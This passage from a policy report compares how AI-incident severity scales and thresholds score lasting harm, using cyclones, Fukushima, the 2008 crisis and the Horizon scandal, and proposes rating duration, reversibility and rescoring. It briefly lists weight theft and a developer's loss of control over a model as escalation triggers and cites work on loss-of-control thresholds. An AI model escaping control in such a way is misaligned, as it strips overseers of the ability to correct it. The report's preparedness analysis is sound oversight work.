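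The table scores six events on three scales. The scores are this reference's own. None of the events involved AI, so the scores are based only on whether the harm was large enough, not on what each definition requires of an AI system. As before, "thousands" of deaths in OpenAI's threshold means at least 2,000, and "hundreds of billions" of dollars means at least $200 billion. Each event is scored on deaths or monetary losses, whichever researchers have measured better. An arrow shows that the score changes between immediate and total harm.

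| Event | Immediate harm | Total harm | MIT level | California's threshold | OpenAI's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average US cyclone | 24 deaths | 7,170–11,430 deaths over 14 years | Substantial → Severe | Below → above | Below → above |
| Fukushima accident | 50–60 deaths | About 2,600 deaths | Substantial → Severe | Borderline → above | Below → above |
| 2008 financial crisis | Over $1 trillion | About $20 trillion in the US alone | Catastrophic | Probably above | Above |
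| 1918 influenza | At least 50 million deaths | The same, plus disputed effects on survivors | Catastrophic | Above | Above |
| CrowdStrike outage | $5.4 billion | Little more on record | Severe | Probably below | Below |
| Horizon | Often tens or hundreds of pounds per false shortfall | Over 13,300 people compensated, with more than £1.7 billion | Negligible → Severe | Below | Below |

Only 76 more deaths would move the cyclone from Substantial to Severe, so this change hardly depends on Young and Hsiang being right. An earlier study found roughly 100 excess deaths per storm within about two months. Counting excess deaths instead of death certificates could therefore raise the level even for a storm with no long-term effect on deaths. The result for OpenAI's threshold depends more on their estimate. If the true toll were a quarter of their lower figure, the average storm would fall just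 short of 2,000 deaths.

Property damage complicates the cyclone's score because raters must use the level of the worst type of harm. The average storm in Young and Hsiang's data probably destroyed a few billion dollars' worth of property in today's money, with a handful of very expensive hurricanes such as Katrina raising the average. That damage alone makes the storm Severe and puts it above California's $1 billion threshold. A rater who followed the rule would give the storm the same score whether it killed 24 people or 11,000.

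The Fukushima figures exclude the earthquake and tsunami. Some 50 to 60 hospital patients and care-home residents died during or soon after the evacuation. The total also includes later evacuation deaths, projected radiation deaths and deaths from higher electricity prices in 21 cities. Without the electricity deaths, it is about 1,360, which is below OpenAI's threshold, so whether the accident was "severe" in OpenAI's sense depends on whether one blames it for Japan's decision to stop its reactors. Fukushima's financial cost could even put it at the top level, Catastrophic, since the Japanese government expects clean-up, compensation and decommissioning to cost more than ¥20 trillion, or well over $100 billion. However, that level is described as "economic collapse", which doesn't fit Japan after 2011.

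Within weeks of Lehman Brothers' failure in September 2008, estimates of the losses on American loans and securities exceeded $1 trillion. American output was then about $15 trillion a year, so a permanent 4% loss of output, discounted at 3% a year, comes to $20 trillion. Both losses score as Catastrophic, and so would a loss of $200 billion, a hundredth of the larger figure.

Under the California statute archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a fall in the value of equity doesn't count as loss of property, so shareholders' losses in 2008 would be excluded. But the law defines property as "tangible or intangible", so Lehman's bondholders could probably claim far more than $1 billion between them. Lost output, the larger and more lasting harm, would still be hard to fit into the definition.

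Most of the CrowdStrike losses came from lost business and staff time, so they probably don't count as property damage either. The outage would rate as Catastrophic only if its total loss were about 19 times its immediate loss, and nothing on record suggests a total that large.

Horizon's score moves furthest, by up to three levels. Compensation is a poor measure of what the postmasters lost, but the Severe level runs from $100 million to $10 billion, so even a large error would leave the score unchanged. A strict rater might count only "direct" losses, the money postmasters handed over. These would reach $100 million if they averaged about £6,000 per person. If they averaged less, the rating for violated rights would still make Horizon at least Substantial. California's threshold would miss Horizon because the harm came from thousands of separate shortfalls over 20 years, and because a wrongful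 conviction is neither an injury nor property damage.

### When later harm changes the level

An event moves up a level if

immediate harm × total-to-immediate ratio ≥ the start of the next level

If incidents were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale across one of the MIT rubric's middle money levels, as many would fall between $1 million and $10 million as between $10 million and $100 million. A ratio of 2 would then move 15% of them up a level, and a ratio of 5 would move 35%. But small incidents are probably much more common than large ones. If losses ten times as large were a tenth as common, a ratio of 5 would move only about 4%.

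The Severe level for deaths is wider still, from 100 to a million. An event that immediately kills 1,000 people would need a ratio of more than 1,000 to move above that level. Ratios between 2 and 5, which are plausible for many cyberattacks, therefore usually don't change an event's level. The events that changed level in the table started with a small toll and had ratios of roughly 50 or more. Disputes about the exact ratio also have little effect on the rating of such events.

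Even a modest lasting loss can push an event over a single threshold if its immediate damage falls just short, whereas a scale with wide levels may give the event the same score either way. For the earlier attack on a region's ports and banks, the ratio of total to immediate damage was about 1.5 if the later loss faded quickly and 7.7 if it was permanent. A larger attack of the same kind would reach OpenAI's $200 billion threshold with $26 billion of immediate damage if the loss was permanent, but would need about $130 billion if the loss faded quickly. An analyst who counted only immediate damage would require $200 billion in both cases, and could dismiss an attack whose total damage eventually reached the threshold.

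### Ten AI incidents and an eight-part test

Gomez and colleagues tried a more elaborate method on real AI incidents. Assessors apply eight criteria in sequence to decide which incidents need an international response. They check whether AI was a cause and whether the case falls outside the rules, as some military uses do. They then escalate three kinds of event immediately, before anyone has confirmed harm: help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, theft of a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), and a developer's loss of control over a model.

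For all other incidents, assessors ask whether the incident shares a cause with earlier ones, in which case they can judge them together. They then rate the type and severity of harm and ask whether the harm is spreading across borders. The last two criteria cover irreversible harm with effects in other countries, and near misses that reveal a weakness elsewhere.

Five of the ten incidents qualified for escalation, two qualified for an alert, and three warranted no international response. Gomez and colleagues designed the framework, chose the incidents and judged the results, and they acknowledge that other assessors might decide differently. The exercise is therefore better evidence of gaps in the criteria than of how well they work.

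One gap in the severity scale is that its descriptions don't cover distress, emotional dependence or loss of dignity. They wouldn't cover lost trust either. Users of the chatbot Grok were making about 6,700 sexualised deepfakes an hour at the peak, but that incident and the chatbot mental-health cases reached only Level 3, one level below the severity trigger. The assessors escalated both anyway after considering the individual cases together. The paper isn't entirely consistent, because it also puts the deepfakes at Level 4 or 5 in aggregate. Apparently the assessors thought the harm was severe but could find no written level that matched it.

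The mental-health cases also exposed a problem with timing. They are one of the "standing conditions" described earlier, so they have no start date to measure from. Such harm is always present in many countries at once. Rules written for events would therefore require an international response either permanently or never.

Gomez and colleagues suggest borrowing a method from banks, which expect some fraud and escalate only when losses exceed a set tolerance. For AI, an abnormal change in the rate, severity or distribution of a harm would trigger escalation. That requires a baseline, and AI companies don't yet measure the same thing. OpenAI counts users with mental-health risk factors. Anthropic looked for what it calls "disempowerment potential" in 1.5 million conversations and found severe cases in fewer than one in 1,000. It reported that they became more common between late 2024 and late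 2025.

A tolerance can also miss lasting harm. If a system does damage from its first day, as Robodebt did, the damage becomes part of the baseline, and a steady rate never triggers an alarm. The number of people harmed can also grow while the rate stays the same. If ChatGPT's user base doubled and the share of users with risk factors stayed at 0.07%, twice as many people would be affected. Regulators would need to limit total harm as well as how fast it grows.

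The most useful part of the framework for estimating lasting damage is its four-layer test of irreversibility. Assessors consider whether responders can contain the incident, regain control, restore the technical systems and, finally, restore society to its earlier state. Technical repair seems to have ended most of the harm from the CrowdStrike outage, but the unpaid loans and stolen records from the attack on Change Healthcare outlasted the repair. A report that stopped at technical repair would make the two events look more alike than they were.

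The framework doesn't make full use of these layers. Its criterion counts irreversible harm only if the harm affects other countries, so Horizon's lasting damage within Britain would not qualify. Gomez and colleagues considered "duration of disruption" as one of 27 candidate criteria, but dropped it because severity and reversibility already covered it. However, an assessor who relied on levels like those in the MIT rubric would lose most of the information about duration.

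### How other fields record time

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) governs the computer systems of banks and other financial firms. According to Gomez and colleagues, its measures of a major incident include more than 100,000 affected clients or 10% of users, effects in at least two member states, a cost above €100,000 and a duration of more than 24 hours. An outage of 25 hours and one of six months both meet the same duration threshold. Unlike California's single-incident rule, DORA also requires firms to combine related incidents with the same cause.

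The Bank of England makes firms set "impact tolerances", which mark the point at which disruption to an important service becomes intolerable. Firms express these at least partly as a length of time. A bank might decide, for example, that customers can manage without card payments for one day but not for three. This forces the bank to think about when an inconvenience turns into lasting harm. An AI developer whose model ran hospital scheduling could set similar limits. However, each firm sets its own limits, so they are a poor way to compare incidents.

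The UK National Risk Register, the government's public list of serious risks, rates a reasonable worst case for each risk on five levels of impact. Its levels for deaths are much narrower than those in the MIT rubric. Each covers roughly a factor of five, and the top one starts above 1,000 deaths. Counting later deaths would move the average cyclone from one of the lower levels to the top, and would raise the hospital attack described earlier, with its ratio of 5, by about one level. Narrow levels therefore capture more of the later harm, but they require better estimates. The register also discusses recovery, in text that accompanies the score.

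Nuclear regulators use the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), which has seven levels, each roughly ten times as serious as the one below. Part of the score reflects how long contamination lasts. When regulators rate a release into the air, they count radioactivity from caesium-137 (half-life 30 years) as 40 times as serious as the same amount from iodine-131 (half-life eight days), partly because caesium contaminates land for decades. Experts can apply this weight within weeks of an accident because they know exactly how fast each substance decays, but nobody knows nearly as well how fast lost trust or output recovers.

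INES ratings have also been revised. Japan first rated Fukushima at level 4, then raised it to 5 within a week and to 7 a month after the accident, as estimates of the radioactive release improved. But INES doesn't measure deaths from a prolonged evacuation or from higher electricity prices, so rescoring could not have accounted for them.

### The case for leaving the scales alone

Developers have to be able to apply a reporting rule within days. In AGORA's copy of the California law, a developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Failing to report can cost a large developer up to $1 million per violation. No company could comply with a duty that depended on how many people would die over the next 14 years. Gomez and Machado warn in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that some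 existing tests, such as whether an incident breached EU laws on fundamental rights, are already impractical under time pressure. Forecasting an incident's social damage in that time would be even harder.

Judging whether an event meets a high threshold also takes only a rough estimate of its size. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) recommends estimating severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, because the history of AI catastrophes is too limited to support precise figures. The table supports this approach for the largest events, since a severe pandemic or a global banking crisis gets the top score whatever an analyst assumes about the aftermath.

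The most serious difficulty is attributing lasting social damage to a particular incident. After re-analyses of long-run studies, researchers have often been unable to tell whether an effect was large or absent. A company facing a penalty would have good reason to point this out, and would sometimes be right. Raters disagree even about harm that has already happened. Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025), in *AI Harmonics*, cite evidence that curators of the AI Incident Database often rate the severity of the same incident differently, partly because they have incomplete information. They would probably disagree more if they also had to judge the next ten years.

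Regulators may also have more urgent problems to solve. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* finds that there are no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Agreeing on these thresholds might save more lives than improving a scale for scoring disasters afterwards.

These are good reasons to keep follow-on harm out of reporting triggers, but much weaker reasons to leave it out of ratings that researchers assign later, since researchers rating Horizon have no 15-day deadline. They also don't apply well to OpenAI's threshold, which the company uses to decide what to guard against before anything has happened. Every figure in that decision is already a forecast, and leaving out the later years amounts to forecasting that they will bring no further harm.

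### Four possible changes

The simplest change is to score duration separately from size. *The Loss of Control Playbook* similarly uses severity and persistence to distinguish "Deviation", "Bounded" and "Strict" loss of control, although its persistence refers to the event and not the aftermath. For AI incidents, a rater could record how long the yearly harm takes to fall by half: less than a month, less than a year, less than ten years, longer, or unknown. The CrowdStrike outage and Horizon are both Severe on the money scale, but the outage would probably be in the shortest class and Horizon in one of the longest.

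A duration score would give raters one more thing to disagree about, and most new incidents would start as "unknown". Broad classes would limit the disagreement. Vei and colleagues make a similar argument for ranking harms by severity instead of giving them exact scores. It would also be better not to multiply the duration and severity scores, because the product would look like a measured total when it was mostly a guess.

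People can often apply a reversibility criterion in the first week, because engineers know early on whether an attack destroyed transformers or only switched them off, and whether usable backups exist. MIT FutureTech could extend the wording it already uses for environmental damage to its other types of harm. *AI-IRS*, the Japan AI Safety Institute's framework for responding to AI incidents, takes a step in this direction by making containment one of its evaluation criteria. It does so partly because organisations that can't tell how far an incident reaches may shut down far more than they need to. Such a response can itself kill people, as it did after Fukushima.

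However, reversible harm may still last for decades if nobody pays to reverse it. The Post Office, for example, could have begun repaying postmasters in 2001. The criterion should therefore record roughly how much time and money a repair would take and whether anyone has committed to it, and should avoid the yes-or-no wording of the EU's AI Act. Companies would have an incentive to call their damage fixable, so somebody else should judge whether it is.

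Rescoring incidents later, perhaps after one, five and ten years, would account for harm that nobody could have seen at the start. Horizon's score would have kept rising as victims came forward. California's law lets a developer amend a report when it learns more, but doesn't require it to look for later harm. Rescoring single incidents works only if the later harm is concentrated enough to notice. Young and Hsiang could detect the later cyclone deaths only by combining hundreds of storms. For similar AI incidents, researchers would have to rescore them in groups, using health and economic records.

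Scoring incidents again years later would be expensive, and the work would need funding long after public interest had faded. Companies would also object to penalties that could grow ten years after an incident. Lawmakers could answer most of this objection by giving the later scores no legal effect. The scores would still improve the estimates used in later safety decisions.

Reporting ranges is the easiest change because analysts mostly have them already. An entry for the average cyclone could read "24 to 11,430 deaths, Substantial to Severe". Deciding which end to use is harder. OpenAI has a rule for a similar problem with capabilities, and has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule that out. Applying this rule without limits to lasting harm would make almost every incident severe, since few analysts can rule out a ratio of 300. A range therefore needs a stated source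 for its upper end, such as the aftermath of a comparable outage. Governments could reasonably plan protection around the upper end and base penalties on the lower one.

Some of these changes could come soon. OpenAI could use the rewrite of its framework that Constantin reported to add a sentence on how many years of economic damage count, which would remove much of the ambiguity in the threshold. California will be slower. From January 2027, a state department must review the law's definitions of frontier models and their developers every year, but it doesn't have to review the definition of catastrophic risk, according to AGORA's copy of the law. The state's emergency office must also start publishing yearly summaries of critical safety incidents. Each summary covers incidents the office has reviewed since the last one, so a death four years after an attack would appear only if someone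 reported it.
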